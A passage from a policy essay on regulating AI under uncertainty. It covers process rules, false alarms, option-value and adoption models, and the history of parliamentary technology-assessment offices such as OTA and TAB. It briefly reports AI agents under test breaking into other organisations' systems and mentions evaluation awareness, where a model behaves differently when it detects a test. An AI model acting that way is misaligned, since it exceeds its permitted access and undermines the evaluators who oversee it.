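A run of successes can also mislead people. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say the earlier successes encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, independently, it succeeds nine times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)⁹. That is still 5% when *p* is about 0.28, so nine successful flights cannot rule out a failure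 rate as high as 28% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Companies have also used demands for proof to delay action. The tobacco industry answered early warnings by calling for more research, and companies did the same to oppose action on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with its campaign, later wrote, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues found that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not list company affiliations for five of its seventeen authors. A note later added to the article says that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Conflicts of interest are a reason to check an argument carefully, but an author with shares in an AI company can still be right that a rule is premature. Casper and colleagues also warn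 against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as part of one camp.

Casper and colleagues' main proposal is to separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with a system, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, for example by making them register a model or report serious incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which would help produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including requirements for independent risk assessments, reports on how people use a system after its release, documented shutdown procedures and protection for whistleblowers.

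Casper and colleagues answer the objection that these duties are too burdensome by pointing out that leading developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. That reply hardly applies to smaller developers. Another objection is that reporting will lead to stricter rules later. They reply that if it does, the information will have persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. This is a fair answer provided developers have to report how many tasks went well, not only the failures.

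California chose to wait in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of the most advanced models, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had argued that there was little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties. There is still little evidence of that, but some evidence of risk arrived less than two years after the veto, when agents under test broke into other organisations' systems.

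### How often have early alarms been false?

If most early warnings turned out to be mistaken, waiting would look wiser. Hansen and Tickner tried to check this in their chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). An earlier volume, from 2001, described only cases in which authorities ignored warnings that proved right. Its editors invited industry to suggest cases in which authorities acted on warnings that proved wrong, but received no suitable ones.

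Hansen and Tickner searched books, articles and websites and interviewed experts, including some from industry and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as an unnecessary alarm or needless regulation. They accepted only four, in which a government had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", at least 67% on their scale, that the activity did not pose that risk.

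| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | An example from their list |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | Acid rain, which damaged sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States |
| The evidence was still unsettled | Brain tumours after more than ten years of mobile phone use |
| Nobody had regulated the suspected risk | A link between the measles vaccine and autism, which large studies did not find |
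| Critics had considered too few of the risks | Nuclear power, where they left out waste and cost |
| Action on one risk would have raised another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| A genuine false alarm | The American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976 |

About a third of the cases are in the first row and another third are in the second. The genuine false alarms also included warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and extra maize planting to guard against a crop disease that did not return.

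Acting on a false alarm can do harm, as the American response to swine flu did. In January 1976 a new virus resembling the deadly influenza of 1918 made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole US population and set aside $135 million for the vaccine. About 40 million people had received it when it became clear that no epidemic was coming. The programme led to some deaths and diverted resources from other health risks.

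Four out of 88 does not mean that fewer than one in twenty precautionary rules is a mistake, because Hansen and Tickner began with cases that critics had complained about, most of them from a few publications. Their list therefore left out needless rules that attracted no published complaint. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to draw a sample from all the measures that governments took on thin evidence and follow each one up.

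Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm is also hard to meet. It excludes unsettled cases, yet a restriction can keep a case unsettled by limiting the use that people would learn from. If every unsettled case had been regulated and eventually proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 33 of the 88 cases. And when a risk is real but small, a rule can still do more harm than good. Critics would call that overregulation, but Hansen and Tickner would count it as a real risk. Tickner had also argued publicly for precaution ten years earlier, as a co-author of *A compass for health*.

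The chapter weakens the critics' case, because they had every reason to list their best examples and about a third of these turned out to be real dangers. It doesn't support the claim that precaution usually targets imaginary risks. It also doesn't show how often precaution is too strict, or how well these findings apply to agents, which developers change every few months.

### What is it worth to keep a choice open?

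Economists have a way of weighing early action against delay when one of the choices is permanent. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, writing about the development of natural areas, and Claude Henry, in separate work, showed that a planner who simply compares expected benefits will choose the irreversible option too readily, because the comparison leaves out the chance to learn something and decide differently. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the extra value of keeping a choice open when new information might change it.

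An invented example shows how it works. A regulator has to decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that is benign with probability 0.8. A benign system yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If the system is harmful, a full release in either period causes an irreversible loss of 50. Releasing it now is worth

0.8 × (10 + 10) − 0.2 × 50 = 16 − 10 = 6

Suppose instead that the regulator waits one period and the truth arrives by itself. The regulator then releases the system only if it is benign, and society enjoys the one period that is left:

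0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting for the information is worth 8 and releasing now is worth 6, so waiting is better by 2, even though it gives up a whole period of benefits. If the regulator learned nothing by waiting, it would face the same odds with less time to benefit. Releasing the system then would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the regulator would keep it off the market, and waiting would be worth 0. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with information and waiting without it, which is 8. A regulator who overlooked this value would compare 6 with 0 and release the system immediately.

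If waiting reveals the truth with probability *k*, it is worth 8*k*, which exceeds 6 only if *k* is above 0.75. A delay is therefore justified only if it offers a good chance of learning the truth. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that Anthropic has asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve future ones. By this reasoning, the value of the proposal depends on how much evaluators can learn in that time.

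The regulator could also allow a pilot at a tenth of the full scale. During the pilot a benign system yields 1 and a harmful one causes a loss of 5. If the pilot always reveals the truth, the regulator releases a benign system in full for the second period and stops a harmful one:

0.8 × (1 + 10) − 0.2 × 5 = 8.8 − 1 = 7.8

That is nearly as good as waiting for free information, and the regulator does not have to hope that the information turns up.

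Real pilots miss things. Suppose the pilot catches a harmful system only with probability *d*, and the regulator releases the system in full after a clean pilot. A harmful system then costs 5 if the pilot catches it and 50 in total if the pilot misses it:

0.8 × 11 − 0.2 × [5*d* + 50(1 − *d*)] = 8.8 − 10 + 9*d* = 9*d* − 1.2

This is more than 6 only if *d* is above 0.8. With weaker detection, immediate release is better, because the pilot loses most of one period's benefits and too often fails to detect the harmful system.

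Reaching 0.8 can take a large pilot. If a harmful agent misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, independently each time, the pilot needs about 16,100 tasks for an 80% chance that the misbehavior occurs at least once, and somebody has to notice it when it does. Evaluation awareness could lower *d* further, though it should affect a pilot with real customers less than a laboratory test, as long as the model cannot tell it is in a pilot.

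The calculation also requires a probability that the system is benign, which nobody can measure for agents. With a loss of 50, waiting for conclusive information is better than immediate release only if that probability is below 5/6, or about 0.83. At 0.85, releasing now is worth 9.5 and waiting is worth 8.5. If two experts estimated the probability at 0.8 and 0.85, they would give opposite advice, and no record of past cases could show which of them was right.

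Whether a release can be reversed changes the answer more dependably. If the first period of use showed that a system was harmful, and withdrawing it then avoided half the loss, releasing now would be worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 25 = 11, and waiting would no longer be worthwhile. The argument for delay is therefore strongest for the powers of an agent whose effects people cannot undo.

Laws can also be hard to undo. A licensing system soon has officials and licence holders with an interest in keeping it, so a legislature that creates one on thin evidence limits its later choices. It can reduce this problem by giving the law an expiry date or by stating in advance what would lead it to tighten or relax the rules. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends such "if-then" triggers for public bodies, with a review every three or six months. Xavier bases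 the scheme on other people's reports and has not tested it.

Keeping an option open is also useless if nobody can exercise it in time. At the 1976 meeting on swine flu, one member of the American advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. That would have preserved the choice to vaccinate at little risk to the public. Officials rejected the idea because distribution would have taken too long. In the 1957 influenza epidemic, people had received only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks occurred. A regulator that lets AI agents spread and plans to intervene later needs to be sure it can do so fast enough.

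### How fast should AI spread?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends this reasoning from one product to a whole economy. In its model, every sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, a disaster will one day reveal that the new technology does more harm than good. Some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back.

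Each quiet year makes people more confident. If μ₀ is the probability at the start and λ the rate at which a disaster would arrive if one is coming, the probability after *t* years without one is

μ(*t*) = μ₀*e*^(−λ*t*) / (μ₀*e*^(−λ*t*) + 1 − μ₀)

Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts at 20%, with an expected wait of 20 years, so λ is 0.05. After 20 quiet years the probability has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it once

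*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη × [*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − 1)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)]

*Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are a sector's output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is what the sector gains today. On the right, μλ is the yearly chance of a disaster, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The bracket is a stuck sector's permanent loss, which equals the old technology's output plus the damage from the new one (δ times its output), minus what the new one still produces. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus a growth rate *g* converts a growing yearly amount into its present value.

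In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society should adopt a new technology gradually, starting with the least dangerous sectors and speeding up as confidence grows. They assume that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and that half the adopting sectors get stuck with the new technology. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, but almost 60 years if the new one grows by 3.8%. Faster progress delays full adoption because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, while a short delay hardly reduces its long-run benefits. The least harmful sectors can still start sooner when growth is faster, after about 9 years instead of 18. Where damage is small compared with output, they find that faster progress speeds up adoption.

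These inputs are assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, to allow for lesser harms. The model's useful result is its direction, since the timetable would change with every input.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would have to know the damage in every sector. They also consider a simpler rule that leaves low-damage sectors free to adopt the technology and bars it from the others until a set date. Even this rule requires ranking sectors by danger, and a general-purpose agent can work across sectors, answering email for both a shop and a hospital.

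In Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper, evidence about a technology's harms arrives with time, however few sectors use it. They chose this assumption for simplicity, and argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans, responding to the paper, calls this assumption "lab learning" and assumes instead that only use can expose a harm. In Gans's model, if a share *x* of the economy adopts a harmful technology in the first of two periods, people discover that it is harmful with probability *x*.

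Suppose each unit of use brings a benefit of 1, and a harmful technology also causes damage of 4 per unit. If the probability of harm is 0.3, full adoption has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 in the first period. Society then learns whether the technology is harmful. If adoption is reversible, society can drop a harmful technology and keep a harmless one, so the second period has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, or 0.63 today if people discount by a tenth. The total is 0.43, so society should adopt the technology fully from the start, even though it expects a loss in the first period.

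The results also depend on whether adoption is reversible and on whether the planner starts as an optimist, who would adopt the technology even without the chance to learn, or a pessimist, who would not. Gans compares each case with a planner who cannot learn.

| How people learn of a harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use (Gans) | Adopt faster | An optimist should slow down; a pessimist may speed up |
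| With time, whatever the level of use (Acemoglu and Lensman) | No change | An optimist should slow down; a pessimist should not change |

The regulator in the earlier example is an optimist, since immediate release was worth 6, and a fully revealing pilot is slower than immediate release. If the probability that the system is benign were 0.7, immediate release would be worth 14 − 15 = −1, and a pessimistic regulator would keep the system off the market. The same pilot would be worth 0.7 × 11 − 0.3 × 5 = 6.2, so the pessimist should run it, which is faster than keeping the system off the market.

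The two models therefore differ in whether they assume that learning requires use, and this assumption also determines how small a useful pilot can be. If the chance of detection rises only in proportion to scale, as Gans assumes, a pilot at a tenth of full scale catches a harmful system one time in ten, and its value is 9 × 0.1 − 1.2 = −0.3. A pilot at scale *x* has a value of −2 + 18*x* − 10*x*², which peaks at 6.1 when *x* is 0.9, barely better than releasing everything at once. Small pilots are worthwhile when their chance of catching a harmful system is much larger than their share of full scale.

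Small trials can reveal some of the risks of agents but not others. A trial in a few hundred offices should show how often an agent pays the wrong supplier, but it would probably miss what happens when agents from thousands of companies bargain with one another. The second case is closer to Gans's assumption. Even wide use does not guarantee learning, as the long history of leaded petrol shows.

The example therefore puts a value on the reporting duties that Casper and colleagues want. Suppose a pilot without such duties catches a harmful system with probability 0.7. The pilot is then worth 5.1, so the regulator would skip it and release the system at once, which is worth 6. If mandatory incident reports raised the probability to 0.9, the pilot would be worth 6.9. Society could then spend anything less than 0.9 on the reporting system and still be better off, even if no one had first proved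 that the AI system was dangerous.

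## How did parliaments assess technology, and did it change decisions?

Better evidence about a technology helps a legislature only if someone gathers it and explains it before members have to decide. Since 1972, several parliaments have paid people to do this. Their studies often changed what legislators knew and sometimes what they debated, but far fewer studies demonstrably changed a law.

### Why did Congress want its own experts?

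In the early 1960s the US government was spending more and more on research, including the Moon landing programme. Congress had to approve the money, but it got much of its technical advice from the agencies that wanted to spend the money. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) describes how members of both parties came to see this as a weakness. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees far too often relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if Congress agreed.

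That October a House subcommittee under Emilio Daddario, a Democrat from Connecticut, began hearings on the problem. A staff study in 1964 found no agreement on what kind of advisory body Congress needed. It suggested making better use of the National Academy of Sciences and hiring more technically trained staff, rather than creating a new agency. Daddario was also becoming worried about pollution and other side effects of technology, and in 1966 he proposed "technology assessment" as a way to anticipate them. The bill he introduced in 1970 was therefore meant both to give Congress advice independent of the executive and to provide early warning of harm.

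Some witnesses thought the second purpose was hopeless. The economist Larry Ruff told the subcommittee that societies are too complex for any committee to work out the effects of technology, even past technology, and that charging polluters a fee would do more good. But a government can set such a fee only after somebody has identified the pollutant and shown that it does harm, and that is part of an assessor's job. Critics in industry feared that technology assessment was regulation in disguise and called it "technology arrestment".

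Daddario and his allies responded by describing the proposed office mainly as a source of information. In the House debate of February 1972, Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, said Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Other members worried that the new office might take some of their powers, and its supporters promised it would not make policy. President Nixon signed the law creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972.

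Kunkle argues that these compromises lasted. Congress kept tight control of OTA, which answered committees' requests more than it looked for problems on its own. The law asked for "early indications" of good and bad effects and let OTA's director start a study after consulting the governing board, but most studies began with a committee. This arrangement works for a legislature that already knows what it is worried about, but it protects poorly against harms that nobody in the legislature has thought of.

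### How did OTA produce a report?

A study usually began when the chair of a congressional committee asked for one, often together with the committee's senior member from the other party. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process*, the staff then checked whether they had the resources, whether they could provide the information, and whether members of both parties were interested. The director took a proposal to OTA's governing board, which decided whether to go ahead. The board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and its chair alternated between the chambers.

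For each major study, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) assembled an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the outcome. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. OTA wanted a wide range of views, so it did not ask the panel to agree, and it took responsibility for the conclusions itself. Its staff did the research and writing, while contractors analysed data or prepared case studies. The staff also ran surveys, visited sites and held workshops, according to a chart of the process in OTA's *The OTA Legacy*.

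Reviewers inside and outside OTA then commented on the draft. After the staff revised it, the director and the governing board had to approve its release. OTA sent the report to the committee that requested it and a summary to every member of Congress, then published it. A full assessment took one to two years.

OTA's reports set out options and their likely consequences without recommending one. A report on a disputed pesticide, for example, might compare a ban, a limit on its use and a programme to develop substitutes. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), contrasted this with the approach of the National Academies, which generally try to reach a consensus on what Congress should do. He argued that members of Congress often do not want to be told what to do and prefer a trustworthy account of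 the pros and cons.

OTA's reports still contained value judgements, even though they left out recommendations. Richard Sclove, a critic of OTA's approach, objected that leaving them out could hide the judgements made in framing a study. For example, analysts who compare three routes for a motorway have already decided not to consider a railway. OTA's advisory panels offered some protection, because a member who favoured the railway could complain before publication, but only if OTA had invited such a person.

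In 23 years the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, shorter background papers and workshop proceedings. Its budget reached $21.3 million in 1995, or $33.4 million in 2019 prices. From 1985 Congress capped its staff at 143 employees. OTA itself reported a staff of about 200, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that counts above the cap may have included contractors. Nearly 5,000 outsiders a year took part in OTA's panels and workshops.

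### How did European parliaments organise the work?

European parliaments that wanted similar advice arranged it in different ways. In France, deputies and senators sit on a joint committee, OPECST, whose individual members lead investigations with help from staff and outside scientists. A member who has spent months on a subject can speak about it with authority in a debate, but has less time and usually less training than a full-time researcher.

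The British Parliament has an internal office, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), whose staff write short, neutral briefings for members. POST can closely match its work to what Parliament is discussing. Members are also more likely to read a briefing of a few pages than a report that took two years, though a briefing has less room for original analysis.

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, contracts technology assessment out to a research institute in Karlsruhe, which runs the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) and has to apply again when the contract ends. According to TAB's latest activity report (TAB, 2026), a group of politicians, one from each parliamentary party, meets monthly and prepares every decision by consensus, from choosing subjects to accepting finished reports. This makes it hard for any party to dismiss a report as its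 opponents' work, but it may also let one party keep an awkward subject off the list. In 2024 and 2025 TAB completed eight full assessments, on subjects such as telemedicine and protecting food supplies from cyberattack, and six shorter studies. An early election interrupted TAB's contact with members of parliament, and the monthly meetings resumed only in September 2025.

The Dutch Rathenau Instituut is publicly funded but independent, and it addresses the public as well as parliament. In the 1990s it studied how Dutch farmers could depend less on pesticides. The people involved disagreed about what that goal meant, so the institute's staff set out the competing definitions of the problem alongside the policy options, and kept checking their findings with those people in interviews and debates.

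A European project called TAMI compared the strengths of technology assessment bodies in 2002 and 2003. Michael Decker and Miltos Ladikas edited its results in a 2004 book from the Europäische Akademie, a German research institute. TAMI's members found that an office inside parliament serves legislators well but has trouble involving the public. A scientific institute is good at analysis, but provoking public debate may conflict with its role. A self-governing public institution can choose its own subjects and methods, but politicians take less part in its work and may have less reason to ask for it.

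### How does a consensus conference work?

The Danish Board of Technology went furthest in involving the public. It introduced a kind of consensus conference in which people with no expertise or personal stake question experts and then write the conclusions. Its second such conference, in November 1989, was about mapping the human genome. Scientists expected to learn much more about people's genes, and the board asked how society should use that knowledge in areas such as prenatal diagnosis, criminal investigations and employment.

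Two groups planned the event, one of experts from different disciplines and one of six members of the Danish parliament's research committee. The board advertised for participants in newspapers and chose 15 citizens who differed in characteristics such as age and background. The citizens met for two weekends to learn about the subject and draw up a list of questions. The planners then recruited 15 experts who could cover all the questions and represented the different positions in the debate.

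The conference itself lasted three days. On the first day, each expert gave a presentation answering some of the citizens' questions. On the second morning, the citizens asked about whatever remained unclear or disputed. They spent the rest of that day and the night writing their own answers to the full list of questions. On the third day, they published their answers and discussed them with the experts and the audience.

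One objection is that 15 volunteers cannot represent a country. Even if the board had picked them at random, about a fifth of such panels would have included nobody with a view held by a tenth of the population, since 0.9¹⁵ is roughly 0.21. People who answer an advertisement and give up two weekends are probably also more interested in the subject than most. A panel's conclusions therefore can't be used to measure public opinion as a poll would.

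The Danish organisers wanted to find out how ordinary people reason about a subject after they have studied it. They also wanted judges without professional or economic interests in the subject, because such interests had dominated the debate. For that purpose, a small panel can be better than a survey, in which most people would answer quickly about something they had barely considered. The method depends heavily on the choice of experts, since the citizens learn most of what they know from them. The planning groups tried to balance the experts' positions, but that is easier for a familiar controversy than for a new technology on which positions have not yet formed.

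### What counts as a difference?

Impact could mean that parliament passed a law because of a study, or merely that a minister read it. TAMI's members defined impact broadly, as any change in what the people involved in a debate know, think or do. They combined these three kinds of change with three subjects a study can cover: the technology, the social conflict around it and the policies.

| Subject of the study | Change in knowledge | Change in opinion and debate | Change in action |
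|---|---|---|---|
| The technology | Legislators learn what is technically possible and what it might lead to | A neglected issue reaches the political agenda | The government orders more research or changes its aims |
| The social conflict | People see which interests and values lie behind a dispute | Opponents rethink their positions or begin to trust each other | Officials bring new groups into the decision |
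| The policies | Legislators learn how well existing policies work | The debate takes in more options, and people see it as fairer | Parliament rejects an option or passes a law |

The Europäische Akademie book predicts that most effects will be on knowledge and the fewest on laws. Earlier research on how policymakers use science had found the same pattern. Policymakers seldom follow a study as a set of instructions (instrumental use). More often, it changes their idea of what the problem is or which part of it is urgent (conceptual use). An assessor also has little control over anything in the last column, because decisions depend on votes, budgets and party agreements.

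This definition is so broad that almost any study somebody reads will count as having had an impact. It is useful for describing what happened, but a parliament deciding whether to pay for an assessment body also needs to know how large and how valuable the changes were, which the table does not show.

### Which studies changed a decision?

One of the clearest examples of influence in the TAMI collection is the 1989 genome conference's effect on a Danish law. Citizens at the conference warned that employers and insurers might use genetic tests to discriminate against people, and that tests might affect compensation for injuries at work. In 1995 parliament passed a law on the use of health information, which had begun as a bill on genetic tests and grew to cover health tests in general. During the negotiations, members of parliament cited the conference as a source of inspiration.

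Denmark might have passed a similar law without the 15 citizens, since the law came more than five years after the conference and many other people were discussing genetic discrimination by then. But the reference in the negotiations is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between a report and a later law. It may also have helped that six members of parliament were involved in the planning, because some legislators knew about the work long before they could use it.

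TAB's study of the Sänger space transport system led to a decision much sooner. In the early 1990s the German government was funding research into very fast flight, most of it for Sänger, a reusable spacecraft. In 1991 the Bundestag's research committee asked TAB how the programme should continue. TAB examined whether the craft was technically feasible, who would want to use it and what effects it might have. It concluded that the programme made sense only if Germany planned to do more in space generally. It offered three options, one of which was to cut back work on Sänger, compare it systematically with other reusable craft and cooperate more with other countries.

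The committee unanimously recommended that option in January 1993, and the Bundestag approved it in March. When members asked in December 1996 what had happened, the government replied that it had been restructuring the programme since 1993 in line with the decision and TAB's findings, and had reduced work on Sänger.

In this case, every step from the report to the change in spending is documented. Germany might have cut the project anyway, because it was extremely expensive and European countries were already reconsidering their joint space plans. TAB may have mattered most by giving all the parties an option they could support, which is a real contribution even if the money would have run out regardless.

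Another TAB report, on research policy for sustainable development, clearly influenced thinking but had less effect on action. TAB proposed criteria for judging research programmes and recommended a new national programme involving every ministry. All the parties in the Bundestag praised the report in March 1999, three parliamentary groups referred to it in formal questions to the government in 2000, and the research ministry took up the criteria. But the ministry declined to set up the programme because, it said, its existing programmes already took the criteria into account. How successful the report appears therefore depends on whether one counts mentions or new programmes.

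OTA's best-known dispute was over missile defence. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a shield against nuclear missiles. OTA commissioned the physicist Ashton Carter to examine the weapons the shield might use, such as lasers that would destroy missiles soon after launch. Carter concluded in a 1984 paper that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to be the basis of public expectations or national policy. One reason was that the Soviet Union could respond, for example by attacking the shield's satellites or building rockets that burned out sooner, leaving less time to hit them.

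Experts from the SDI office and from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, questioned the paper's technical accuracy. OTA's director asked three other analysts to review it. They praised it and advised against withdrawing it. The Congressional Research Service takes this account from a paper by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that accused OTA of bias and considered the three reviewers unsympathetic to missile defence.

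The paper influenced the debate over SDI without settling it, and senators were still arguing about OTA's work on the subject in 1988. It gave sceptics better arguments, but supporters of SDI attacked the source of those arguments instead of changing their minds. The paper's effect on decisions is much less clear. Congress kept funding the research, though it regularly granted less than the administration requested. Many physicists outside OTA were also criticising the plan, and Congress had other reasons to save money, so nobody can say how much of the restraint was due to the paper.

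### Why is impact so hard to prove?

Knowing what a study changed requires knowing what parliament would have done without it. Suppose an assessment body publishes 20 studies, and in 14 cases parliament later chooses an option that the study presented favourably. If parliament would have chosen the same option anyway in 12 of those cases, the studies changed two of those 14 decisions, but the body could list all 14 as successes in its annual report.

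The way these bodies choose their subjects makes their influence even harder to measure. OTA's staff looked for subjects that interested both parties, and TAB's subjects need support from every party. Congress and the Bundestag were therefore more likely than usual to act on those subjects, whatever the studies found. Comparing subjects with and without a study would overstate the studies' influence.

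References to a study in a debate are also weak evidence that it changed a decision. Legislators hear from lobbyists, ministries, universities and constituents, and they tend to cite whichever source supports a position they already hold. A study's influence can also be missed, because a minister who reads a critical study and quietly drops a plan produces no law and may never mention the study.

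Politics can also limit an assessment's effect, regardless of its quality. In 2003 a Belgian minister from the Green party asked two citizen panels for advice on approving field trials of genetically modified crops. The project finished in May, but by June there was a new government without the Greens, and the organisers could no longer be sure that anyone would use the advice.

Most of the traced cases come from people with an interest in the result. TAMI's members, who included staff of European assessment institutes, collected examples from the institutes' own practice to illustrate each kind of impact. These examples show that an assessment can contribute to a law or a spending decision, but not how often this happens. OTA's critics were no more systematic. In 1979, one Senate chairman reported their complaint that most of the office's studies ended up gathering dust in a warehouse.

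Assessment bodies are also tempted to report what they can count, as the Austrian institute describes in a profile for EPTA, the network of European parliamentary assessment bodies. The institute's annual reports cover publications, talks and research grants, but it finds political impact harder to measure. An institute that pursued only those countable results could succeed even if no legislator read its work.

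TAMI's members proposed that an assessment body should decide before each project what it hopes to change and how much change it can realistically expect. It would then look for specific signs of that change, for example in official records, press coverage, opinion surveys or interviews with the people involved. Setting these expectations in advance would stop it from picking out whatever successes turned up afterwards, but it would still need something to compare the results with.

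A parliament could easily test how a briefing affects what its members know. It could send the briefing to a random half of them a week before the others and ask both groups the same factual questions during that week. The same method would reveal little about how briefings affect legislation, because all the members vote on the same bill and talk to each other before the vote.

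## Why were some assessment bodies closed while others lasted?

An assessment body can help a parliament follow a slowly emerging risk only if it stays open long enough. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, and the Danish and Flemish bodies lost their public funding in about 2012. Similar offices in Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands still operate. OTA's closure is the best documented, because members of Congress debated it in public and voted on it several times. Most of their complaints dated from soon after OTA opened, but by 1995 Congress had a new majority that wanted to cut the legislature's own spending, and many new members who had never used OTA.

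### How did OTA lose its funding?

In November 1994 the Republicans won control of both chambers for the first time in four decades, after promising to cut Congress's own spending. A few conservatives had tried to end funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1993 with little success, according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, a history of the office. By March 1995 Senator Connie Mack of Florida, who chaired the Senate subcommittee on Congress's budget, intended to end it. FYI's *On the Edge* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, reported that congressional leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the $2.4 billion legislative budget. OTA cost about $22 million a year.

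The House's budget bill contained no money for OTA. During the debate on 21 June, printed in the Congressional Record (1995), the Democrat Vic Fazio proposed restoring $18.6 million. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, offered a substitute that would give $15 million to the Congressional Research Service, the part of the Library of Congress that answers members' questions, to take over a smaller OTA. The rest of the Library would lose $16.6 million to pay for it.

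FYI's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) reports that the House accepted Houghton's substitute by 228 to 201, then rejected the amended proposal by 214 to 213. Democrats protested that Republican leaders had ignored two Democrats who were still trying to vote. The next day the leaders agreed to cancel the result and vote again. The amendment then passed by 220 to 204, as the roll call in the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) confirms. About 30 Republicans voted for it.

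The House adopted the amendment to transfer OTA's money and staff, but the plan later failed in the Senate and in the negotiations between the two chambers. The Congressional Research Service later wrote that the amendment "was not passed", even though the same history quotes a Senate committee report acknowledging that the House had adopted the transfer.

The Senate considered a different plan to save OTA on 20 July. Ernest Hollings, a Democrat from South Carolina, proposed giving it $15 million and eventually merging it with the General Accounting Office (the GAO's name until 2004) and the Government Printing Office. His co-sponsors included two Republicans, Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens. Mack moved to table the amendment, which would kill it without a direct vote, and the Senate agreed by 54 to 45. According to FYI's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee*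 (1995), all but one of the Republicans likely to negotiate the final bill had opposed keeping OTA.

On 27 July, those negotiators removed the $15 million for the Congressional Research Service and provided about $3.6 million to shut OTA down. When the House debated the final bill on 6 September, James Moran, a Virginia Democrat, warned that Congress would come to rely more on highly paid lobbyists for technical information. Another Democrat, Tim Roemer of Indiana, supported the bill because he thought Congress should share in the sacrifice of balancing the budget. Both speeches are in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 1854, Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995). OTA closed at the end of September.

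Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the 1972 law that created it. Congress could therefore revive the office by funding it again and appointing a governing board and an advisory council. In 2019 the House voted to give OTA $6 million for the following year, but the final budget contained nothing for it.

### Was OTA redundant, slow or biased?

Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the bill in the House, argued mainly that OTA duplicated other agencies. He called its staff good professionals but said the Congressional Research Service and GAO could do the same studies. Kunkle found that members had raised the same concern when Daddario first proposed the office.

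The agencies did sometimes study the same subject, but in at least one case the second study seems to have been worth paying for. In 1994 Congress asked OTA to examine the Social Security Administration's plan to spend more than $1 billion on computers, although GAO had already found problems with it. OTA judged the plan sound but said that officials had not thought enough about how they would use the computers. According to The New Atlantis, Congress then used OTA's options to save several hundred million dollars.

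OTA and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) also worked very differently. One CRS employee who had spent time at OTA told The New Atlantis that a task of about two weeks used to count as a "major project" at CRS. The Senate Appropriations Committee wanted OTA closed, but it rejected the House's plan to transfer OTA's work to CRS because the two bodies had quite different purposes and methods. It thought a merger would substantially harm CRS. If CRS had already been doing OTA's work, a merger should have done it little harm.

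Mack made a better version of the argument in the Senate debate (Congressional Record, 1995). He complained that OTA had written about estimates of national health spending, which had little to do with technology, but had produced nothing on the superconducting super collider, a giant particle accelerator and one of the largest scientific projects Congress had considered. Hollings replied that OTA could study only what committees requested, and that the chairmen who favoured the collider had not wanted a study. The law did allow other ways to start a study, but in practice OTA depended on committees. The collider shows the weakness of that arrangement, since those best placed to request an assessment of a project may already support it.

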